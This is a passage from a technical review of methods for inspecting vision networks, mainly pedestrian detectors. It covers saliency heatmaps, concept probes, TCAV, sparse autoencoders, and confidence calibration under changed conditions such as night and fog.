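*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines an older type of image classifier, not a deep network, that was good at recognising horses. The heatmaps highlighted a photographer's source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. The test images came from the same collection and had the same tags, so accuracy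 on them couldn't reveal the problem. The group also developed a method that sorts heatmaps into clusters, so that a person can inspect a few from each cluster instead of going through thousands one by one.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources as their training images, but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the text markers that label the left or right side of the body.

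Kim and Canny (2017) trained a driving network to predict steering and to produce its own map of the image regions it used. They then blanked out the highlighted regions one at a time and found that some had no real effect on the steering. D-RISE has shown that ordinary detectors can rely on context, such as ski poles when detecting skis or a tap when detecting a sink. In other images, a detector relied on one small part of the object, such as the Apple logo on a laptop. It is harder to say whether these are faults. Context helps people to recognise objects too, and a detector that uses the pavement to find a distant pedestrian may perform better as a result. An automatic check that most of the heatmap lies inside the box would flag both good and bad uses of context.

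### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian's head and legs may look right only because the method tends to highlight outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so the heatmaps should change a great deal. Plain gradients passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture even after the higher layers were randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

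When Petsiuk and colleagues ran this check on D-RISE, random weights made its maps unintelligible, as they should. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that maps of random noise also score well on such checks. They also defended some of the methods that had done badly. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and strongly active units there probably still affect the output strongly, so even a faithful map should change only partly. A failed check is therefore a reason for suspicion, but researchers still disagree about how much similarity is too much.

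Other tests of heatmap quality measure different things. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object that people have outlined. This penalises an accurate map of a network that relies on traffic lights outside the outline. The deletion test removes the brightest pixels first and measures how quickly the network's score falls. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but again uses unnatural images. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of methods for object detectors, describes RISE favourably because its maps are smooth and more consistent with human explanations. That consistency has drawbacks for a safety reviewer, since the maps that matter most are those that differ from what a person would expect.

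### Cues that the reviewer doesn't know about

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether the heatmap reveals it. Petsiuk and colleagues trained detectors on images with artificial markers and report that D-RISE located the resulting biases better than methods designed for classifiers. The researchers can calculate how much of the heatmap covers the marker because they know where it is, but a reviewer of a real detector doesn't know what to look for.

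In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal a spurious cue to someone who hadn't been told about it. They added artificial cues to medical and other images and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. Some cues were easy to see, such as a tag, and others were not, such as a blurred background. The methods were ineffective, especially for the blur. A heatmap can show that the background matters, but not that its sharpness is the reason. Some heatmaps also raised false alarms by pointing to a cue that the network didn't use.

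This result limits what reviewers can conclude when they find nothing wrong in the heatmaps. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on images from two cameras might have learned that the sharper camera was used in busier streets. Its heatmaps could still look normal, with the pedestrian highlighted in every one.

### Two functions with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures occur however well a method is implemented. Their main result covers attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties. For model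 classes as flexible as most neural networks, such attributions can do no better than random guessing at answering certain questions about how the model behaves near the input.

An example with one input shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and compare two scores:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = 2x - 4\max(0,\; x - 0.75)$$

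Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method gives the coat an attribution of 1 in both. But if the coat becomes slightly brighter, the first score rises and the second falls. An engineer who reads the attribution as "a brighter coat makes her easier to detect" would be wrong about the second model.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which are enough to answer this question for very small changes, or D-RISE, whose maps aren't complete in this sense. It also doesn't imply that attributions always fail. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, an engineer can find out how a brighter coat affects the model's output by brightening the coat and running the model again.

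Kwiatkowska and Zhang also object that heuristic explanations are not robust to adversarial changes. They describe an alternative that uses formal verification to find a smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, however the other inputs vary within a stated range. In the example with the head and legs, either a visible head or visible legs alone would be enough. The guarantee is exact, but a decision can have several equally valid explanations, and finding one for a large detector runs into the computational limits of verification.

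### Whether heatmaps help people predict errors

In the most encouraging user study, which is also one of the smallest, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its answers to 27 students with some knowledge of machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible reason rose from 12 to 25. This was an easy case, because the snow was visible and occupied much of the picture.

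Predicting what a network will do on a new image is harder. In an online study with 64 participants, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that people who saw heatmaps correctly predicted a classifier's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge a classifier's answers. Heatmaps helped them no more than similar training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

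*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,150 participants. Some heatmaps helped people recognise a biased classifier, but none helped them understand failures on a varied collection of everyday photos. These studies used classifiers and mostly untrained participants, so a specialist who works with one detector for months may do better. Still, the results suggest that heatmaps are more useful for spotting a single large shortcut than for anticipating individual misses.

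### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these results. They reply that a heatmap suggests what to test and was never meant to prove anything. Schwalbe similarly writes that manual inspection is useful in practice only if it leads to further analysis or a remedy, such as new test cases, additional training data or a monitor in the car. The horse study fits this view, because the convincing evidence came from moving the tag.

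Suppose a reviewer notices that a dozen heatmaps of a pedestrian detector highlight traffic lights. The team collects 300 street scenes with a traffic light and no pedestrian, and edits the light out of a copy of each. If the detector gives false alarms in 45 of the originals and in 3 of the edited copies, the detector relies on traffic lights to some extent, provided the editing itself had no effect. This conclusion would stand even if the heatmaps were unfaithful. The heatmaps helped the team choose which of thousands of possible cues to test, but they add little to the evidence once the test is done.

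If the false alarms are equally rare in both sets, the team can drop this suspicion, but the detector may still rely on something else. A review that raises no suspicions is even weaker evidence that the detector is sound. As with a test search that finds nothing, planted faults can help to estimate how reliably the review finds problems. A team can train several versions of the detector with planted shortcuts, mix them with normal versions and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to pick them out. The planted shortcuts should include some that a heatmap shows poorly, such as blur, or the estimate will be too high.

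## Inspection through concepts and internal features

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not what the network recognised there. If the heatmap highlights the woman's head, the detector may have responded to a head, to any round shape or to the contrast between her hair and the wall. With other inspection methods, engineers look for human concepts in the network's internal state. They can choose a concept and search for it, or let an algorithm find features and then try to name them.

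### Building a probe for "head"

A concept probe is a small model that predicts from a layer's values whether a concept is present. To build one for "head", engineers collect images in which people have marked the heads. They run the detector on these images, record the outputs of one layer and fit a linear formula that predicts the marked areas from those outputs. The detector stays unchanged. The formula has one weight per filter, and engineers treat the list of weights as the direction of "head" in that layer. Moving the layer's values in this direction raises the probe's score for "head".

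Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used such probes to locate concepts as well as detect them. In a slightly simplified form, the probe calculates for each position $p$ in the layer's grid

$$M(p) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k A_k(p)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $A_k(p)$ is the output of filter $k$ at that position. Suppose a layer has three filters with weights 2, −1 and 1.5, and $b$ is −2. At a position where the filters output 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the sum is 1.3 and the probe gives a head a probability of 0.79. At another position, with outputs of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is −2.4 and the probability is 0.08. The last step enlarges this grid of probabilities to the size of the image. The formula is deliberately simple, because a more powerful probe could learn to recognise heads by itself and would then reveal little about the detector.

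Fong and Vedaldi fitted probes for hundreds of concepts to AlexNet, an early image classifier. For between 76% and 92% of the concepts, depending on the layer, a combination of filters located the concept at least as well as the best single filter. In the last convolutional layer, eight filters were enough for the best results on parts of objects, and 16 on whole objects. Many filters also served several concepts, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. AlexNet therefore uses the kind of distributed representation described earlier.

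A probe covers only a small part of the internal state. YOLOv3's last backbone layer has 1,024 filters, so probes for five body parts describe at most five of that layer's 1,024 dimensions.

### Testing whether the network uses a concept

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about heads. The later layers may still ignore it. Suppose one value in a layer, $h$, is 1 if a head is visible and 0 otherwise, another value, $l$, does the same for legs, and the later layers calculate the score as

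$$s = 0.2 + 0.6\,l .$$

A probe can read $h$ and recognise every head, yet the score doesn't depend on heads at all.

An intervention can reveal this. Engineers run the network up to the chosen layer, change the values there and let the remaining layers continue. With head and legs both visible, the score is 0.8. Setting $h$ to 0 leaves it at 0.8, while setting $l$ to 0 lowers it to 0.2. For a concept spread over many units, they can remove its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) from the layer's values $a$:

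$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v .$$

An inaccurate direction can give a wrong result. If everyone in the probe's training images has both head and legs in view, the probe may give $h$ and $l$ equal weight. Removing that direction sets both values to 0 and the score falls to 0.2, so the engineers wrongly conclude that the detector uses heads. They can avoid this mistake by adding images that show legs without a head and heads without legs. Interventions can also produce internal states that no real image would cause, and the later layers may react to these in unusual ways.

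*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced a widely used test called TCAV. It calculates how the score for a class changes when the layer's values move very slightly in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this change is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of the increases does not affect the TCAV score. Like a gradient heatmap, TCAV relies on slopes, so it can miss influences on a class score that is already at its maximum.

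Even a probe fitted to random images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and reject concepts whose TCAV scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading result that linked dots to zebras.

TCAV was also tested on networks whose reliance on captions could be measured directly. Four classifiers were trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that were more reliable for some classifiers than for others. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at heatmaps correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

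TCAV helped to explain a known error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease also affected the network's scores for mild disease. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) adapted TCAV to object detectors in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. When the detector misses a person, they take the candidate box that best overlaps the person, even if the final step discarded it, and calculate how the box's score depends on the concept. An engineer could use this to ask whether the detector's response to the woman's head raised or lowered her score of 0.41.

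### How much a concept's direction varies

A probe's training can cause it to miss a concept that the network represents. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, looked for a representation of the digit 3 inside a traffic sign classifier that was 98.2% accurate. With one common training objective, the probe's average overlap with the true position of the digit was 0.09. When they pretrained the probe on a simpler task, the overlap rose to 0.47. An engineer who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the network hardly represents the digit.

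Mikriukov and colleagues measured how much directions vary between runs. They fitted probes for "head", "legs" and "torso" 15 times in each of ten layers of three detectors, from different starting conditions. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In YOLOv5, probes with one weight per filter had average similarities of 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the layer. Probes with a separate weight for each filter at each position had averages of 0.35 to 0.71. These probes have many more weights, and each concept had only 80 training images. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend the simpler kind for most purposes, with at least 40 to 60 examples.

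These numbers are somewhat favourable, because the training images were artificial, with cut-out body parts pasted onto random noise. The experiment also kept each detector fixed. After retraining a detector, engineers have to refit the probes.

A direction can also depend on which examples of a concept the engineers choose. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested whether two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and the detector Mask R-CNN represent body parts in the same way for people of different sizes. Schwalbe fitted probes for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes, first on people of all sizes and then on each of three size groups.

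In the layers where the probes worked best, the direction for each size group had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the direction for all sizes. The direction for the smallest people differed most. Training a probe on only one size group sometimes made it worse even for that group, which suggests that the networks use partly the same representation for all sizes. Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size, although a similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions.

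The test also left out anyone whose estimated height was less than a fifth of the image height. For a camera with a vertical field of view of 40 degrees, that excludes a person 1.7 metres tall more than about 12 metres away. A requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres mainly concerns people who appear smaller in the image than any in this test.

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) starts with a separate direction for each image instead of one for the whole concept. If the directions for "head" fell into two groups, such as faces and the backs of heads, their average would hide the split.

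### Checking that body parts belong to people

Probes also make it possible to check rules about concepts that don't appear in the detector's output. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, start from the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They used probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, but not whole heads, so they tested the rule that any pixel showing one of these five parts should lie inside a box the detector has labelled as a person.

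Probes and detectors give graded values, so Schwalbe and colleagues score the rule with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In one version, "$a$ or $b$" has the value $a + b - ab$, and "if $a$, then $b$" has the value

$$1 - a + ab .$$

At a pixel on the arm of the woman beside the van, the probe for arms might give 0.8, the probe for wrists 0.5 and the others 0. The value for "this is a body part" is then $0.8 + 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.9$. For "this is a person", the method uses the score of the box around the pixel. The alarm value is 1 minus the rule's truth value.

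| Score of the woman's box | Truth of the rule | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| No box | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With yes-or-no logic and a threshold of 0.5, the last two cases would look the same. The choice of formula also matters. Another standard version of "if $a$, then $b$" uses $b/a$ whenever $b$ is smaller than $a$, which causes many false alarms. For a background pixel with values of 0.02 for "body part" and 0.01 for "person", it gives a truth value of 0.5, while the formula above gives 0.98.

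Schwalbe and colleagues applied the rule to Mask R-CNN and to EfficientDet D1, a detector about a third its size. Both were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos. The researchers fitted the probes to the training images and tested the rule on the 5,000 validation images. Checking the rule on a new image requires no labels, but measuring how well it finds errors does. They counted an image as faulty if a missed person covered at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window.

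The alarm was fairly good at locating errors. The alarm value was higher for a pixel on a missed person than for another pixel 83% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 85% of the time for EfficientDet. The alarm was much worse at identifying faulty images. It ranked a faulty image above a fault-free one only 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 70% of the time for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing.

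The share of errors found depends on the alarm threshold. With a strict threshold, the rule flagged about 10% of EfficientDet's faulty images, and at least 95% of its alarms were correct. With a lenient one, it flagged 98%, and 60% of its alarms were correct. However, the published scores imply that nearly 60% of EfficientDet's images were faulty by this definition, so flagging every image would have done almost as well as the lenient threshold. The image-level figures support the claim that the rule reliably identifies a minority of faulty images, which is weaker than Schwalbe and colleagues' claim that it recovered most of EfficientDet's errors.

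The probes' accuracy limits these results. Their highest overlap with the labelled body parts was 0.44, for eyes in Mask R-CNN, and the overlap was only 0.15 for wrists in EfficientDet. The labels were also rough, because a program drew them as circles and lines around marked points on the body.

Manually inspecting the images that broke the rule most clearly was more informative. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew boxes that were too small when an obstacle split a person into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. An ordinary test on the same labelled images would have counted the missed people without showing what they had in common. These patterns also suggest a remedy, such as training on more images of partly hidden people.

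The rule can reveal a missed person only if the network has recognised a body part. If the layer contains no trace of the woman's head or limbs, the probes find nothing, the rule holds and the miss goes undetected. The input characteriser in the Audi study had the same weakness. Rules can also contain their writers' assumptions about typical bodies, and Schwalbe and colleagues warn that this could make the resulting safety guarantees unfair.

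A later paper, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), proposes searching for inputs that make a network violate concept-based rules, instead of waiting for violations to appear in a test set. This is the kind of directed search described earlier, with a rule as its target.

### Feature visualisation

Probes find only the concepts that engineers think of. Feature visualisation starts from a unit in the network instead. An algorithm takes an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase that unit's output. The final image is supposed to show what the unit responds to.

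But the picture shows only what activates the unit most strongly. Let $h$ be the visible share of a person's head, from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

$$u_1 = h, \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\; 10h - 9)$$

Two units that both reach their maximum of 1 for a fully visible head could have the same visualisation. But if a van covers a fifth of the head, one unit might give 0.8 and the other 0. A reviewer who saw only the visualisations could not predict this difference.

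*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that knowing a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and the inputs that produce them, doesn't guarantee a useful prediction of its output for other inputs. The only exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. The paper also shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading.

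Geirhos and colleagues propose a check for feature visualisations of unaltered networks. If a visualisation explains how a classifier recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as real photos of cats. They tested this on the final units of the classifier Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for real photos differed from those for the visualisation of their own class about as much as from those for photos of other classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

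Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people learn from these pictures what a unit responds to. They used 767 randomly chosen units from nine vision models and more than 1,900 participants. For each unit, participants saw examples of what activated it strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new photos activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photos, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse on every model when the examples were synthetic visualisations.

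The 80% figure is optimistic, because the two new photos were among those that activated the unit most and least. Participants' performance dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme photos. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to interpret. Participants found the units of two modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, harder to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, a much older and smaller model.

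### Labelling units automatically

The backbone of YOLOv3 has 17,856 filters. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 300 hours. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a method that automates this work. It links each unit in a model to relevant images from the data. A second model, trained on both images and text, then converts those images into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Each unit then has an entry in a searchable database.

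An engineer could search this database for units related to "traffic light" and see which training images they are linked to. They could also use it to compare two versions of a detector, even if retraining has moved a concept to different units. SemanticLens covers far more of a network than a handful of probes can. But its descriptions depend on the second model, another proxy that engineers have to check. A unit with several unrelated meanings is also difficult to describe in a single entry. And finding a unit for traffic lights doesn't show that it affects pedestrian scores, so the engineer still needs an intervention or a set of test images to check that.

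### Sparse autoencoders

Since one unit often takes part in several features, some researchers try to separate the features before naming them. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's values as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to pictures of aircraft. It takes the 768 values $x$ that a vision model calculates for each patch of an image and turns them into 8,192 features $z$, from which it then tries to restore the original values:

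$$z = \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_2$$

Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the average size of the features, which pushes most of them towards zero. It requires no concept labels. Afterwards, people look at the images that activate each feature and try to name it.

This works only if the data distinguish the features. In the earlier example with four units and six concepts, a head with a post produces the same state as a wheel with a bag, so a sparse autoencoder cannot distinguish the two pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that restoring the original values can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. A detector trained only on people with visible heads and shoulders might therefore produce one feature for both.

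Unlike most inspection methods, a sparse autoencoder comes with a measure of how much of a layer it captures, which is the share of the variation in $x$ that $\hat{x}$ reproduces. The aircraft study reports that its features preserve most of the original information. But an autoencoder can reproduce a high share of the variation and still miss something rare. Suppose the total variance of a layer's values is 1, and a wheelchair adds a signal of size 3 in one patch out of 1,000. That signal contributes about $0.001 \times 3^2 = 0.009$ to the variance, so an autoencoder that reproduces 95% of the variance could omit wheelchairs.

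The results also vary between runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). If a reviewer finds a feature for traffic lights in one run but not in the next, its absence is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent traffic lights. Also in 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed a variant for large vision models that is meant to be more stable.

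Most recent applications to images are outside car safety. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to help label the physical traits of organisms. The closest to pedestrian detection is *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies models that judge from pictures of building sites whether a machine might strike a worker. It argues that these models raise false alarms when the picture shows a worker and an excavator safely positioned, because the two often appear together in dangerous scenes.

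That study trained sparse autoencoders on several layers to test whether single features represent the worker, the excavator and the relation between them. It selected the best features on one part of the data and evaluated them on another, to avoid being misled by features that fit the labels by chance. Here too, the study started from the false alarms and used the autoencoders to explain them.

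In a 2025 paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues advised using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. For a pedestrian detector, this would mean using a probe trained on labelled images to look for known concepts such as heads, and an autoencoder to look for cues nobody has thought to label. If the autoencoder found a feature for wet kerbstones that was often active when the detector drew a box, engineers could collect pictures of wet kerbs with nobody nearby and count the false alarms.

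## Confidence scores and other numerical indicators of error

Probes and autoencoders take a lot of work and describe only part of a network. A detector also produces numbers, chiefly the confidence score of each box, that might indicate its errors and take almost no extra work to obtain. Engineers can read these numbers without labels, for example on a foggy night in a town where nobody has annotated any images. The numbers are useful only if they track the error rate, which engineers cannot measure there without labels.

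### What a score of 0.62 should mean

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of correct predictions. Of all the boxes that score 0.62, like the one around the woman beside the van, 62% should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this for a classifier as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

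where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. For a detector, a correct prediction also needs enough overlap with a real object.

Calibrated scores allow engineers to weigh misses against false alarms. If they would accept $\lambda$ false alarms to avoid one miss, the best rule is to keep every box whose probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) explain in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. For nine false alarms per miss, the threshold is 0.1. If boxes that score 0.05 are correct 20% of the time, applying this threshold to the raw scores discards people the car should react to.

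The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort $n$ predictions into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin $B_m$ with the share that are correct, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Take ten boxes in three bins:

| Score | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
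|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.27 + 0.2 \times 0.20$, or about 0.17. With all ten boxes in a single bin, the average score is 0.69 and the share correct is 0.60, so the ECE falls to 0.09. It falls because scores that are too high and too low partly cancel. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help tell a good box from a bad one.

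The ECE also doesn't account for missed people. The six correct boxes might cover all six people present or six out of sixty, and the ECE would be 0.17 either way. Rescaling the scores can't fix this because, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out, a detector gives no probability that a region without a box is empty. The paper tests a way to derive such a probability from the box scores. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size but left it about as bad as before for other sizes.

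### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern classifiers were typically miscalibrated by 4% to 10%, mostly through overconfidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. For a detector with one class and a raw output $z$, the new score is

$$\sigma(z/T), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

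Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images not used in training. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.62 becomes 0.56 and 0.41 becomes 0.45. No score crosses 0.5, so at that threshold the car reacts to the same people as before.

For one network with 110 layers, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method assumes that the labelled images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process later. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. Their detector had a calibration error of 12.8% on everyday photos. They recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores. Fitting the function on photos from the same collection reduced the error to 1.3%, but fitting it on photos from a different collection raised the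 error to 14.2%.

### Disagreement and distance

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose five detectors give the woman scores of 0.62, 0.70, 0.35, 0.58 and 0.20. The average is 0.49, and the wide spread suggests that her detection depends on the random starting point. Five scores between 0.47 and 0.51 could have the same average, but their narrow spread would not suggest this problem. The car has to run all five networks. As in differential testing, a blind spot shared by all the networks would not show up in the spread.

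Other indicators measure how far the model's internal state is from the states recorded in training. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a toolbox that stores the on/off patterns of selected units for the training images and compares each new image's pattern with them. If a new image gives 10110 and the closest stored pattern is 10100, the two differ in one unit. The monitor has to track few units or tolerate some differences, because otherwise almost every image would have a new pattern.

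A familiar pattern doesn't guarantee a correct output, because the monitored layers may have lost all information about a person. The same weakness limited the input characteriser.

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) calculates an image's uncertainty by subtracting each box's confidence score from 1 and averaging the three lowest results. With the detector Faster R-CNN, an image containing none of the known kinds of object had a higher uncertainty than an ordinary image 94% of the time. This figure was 99.8% for photos of house numbers but only 84% for everyday photos of other objects. Average precision also fell as uncertainty rose.

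However, an image can have high uncertainty just because it contains no known object, as with a familiar but empty road. Low uncertainty in an image where the detector has missed an object is more dangerous. If three parked cars each score 0.95, the image has an uncertainty of only 0.05, even if the detector has missed a woman standing between them.

All these indicators can also serve as alarms while the car is driving, for example to make it slow down or rely more on its other sensors.

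### When conditions change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such methods under changed conditions. They distorted the test images of two collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion got stronger. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across the 80 combinations of distortion and strength.

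| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Good calibration on ordinary test images usually didn't carry over to distorted ones. Ensembles were the most robust, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

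Those were image classifiers. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on street images from clear days and tested them on a second collection with fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of them gave these results:

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | People found, clear day | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
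| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

At night, the share of people YOLO11m found fell by a third, even though its calibration improved by a third. An engineer who looked only at calibration would conclude that the detector works slightly better in the dark. The two collections may differ in more than the weather, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in detection.

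Kuzucu and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial fog. The calibration error of their recalibrated detector rose only from 9.0 to 10.0, but a combined measure of missed objects, false alarms and imprecise boxes rose from 56.8 to 69.5. Other distortions raised the calibration error to 16.4.

A score threshold can fail in new conditions too. Taylor and colleagues set one on clear-day images so that YOLOv8x would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Thresholds set separately for night images restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No braking system could use a detector with that many false alarms, so resetting the threshold for night doesn't solve the problem.

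### Predicting accuracy without labels

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated in a new town, engineers can average them over unlabelled images to estimate the share of its boxes that are correct. However, they need labels to check the calibration. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead estimates the model's accuracy on the unlabelled images first, then adjusts the scores to match.

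Another approach compares many models. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers that did better on old test images also did better on new ones. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined this relation across many datasets and kinds of model. When they plotted accuracy in new conditions against accuracy in familiar ones, with the axes suitably rescaled, the models often lay close to a straight line. An engineer who knows the line can use it to estimate another model's accuracy in the new conditions, but finding the line requires labels from those conditions.

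*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) estimates a model's accuracy on new images without labels for them. It uses the agreement between two models, which is the share of images on which both give the same answer, calculated like the fidelity of a substitute model. Where models' accuracy on new images plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones followed a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Ignoring the stretched axes, suppose one pair agrees on 80% of familiar images and 60% of new ones, and another pair on 90% and 75%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.6. A model with 86% accuracy on familiar images should then reach $1.5 \times 0.86 - 0.6$, or 69%, on the new ones.

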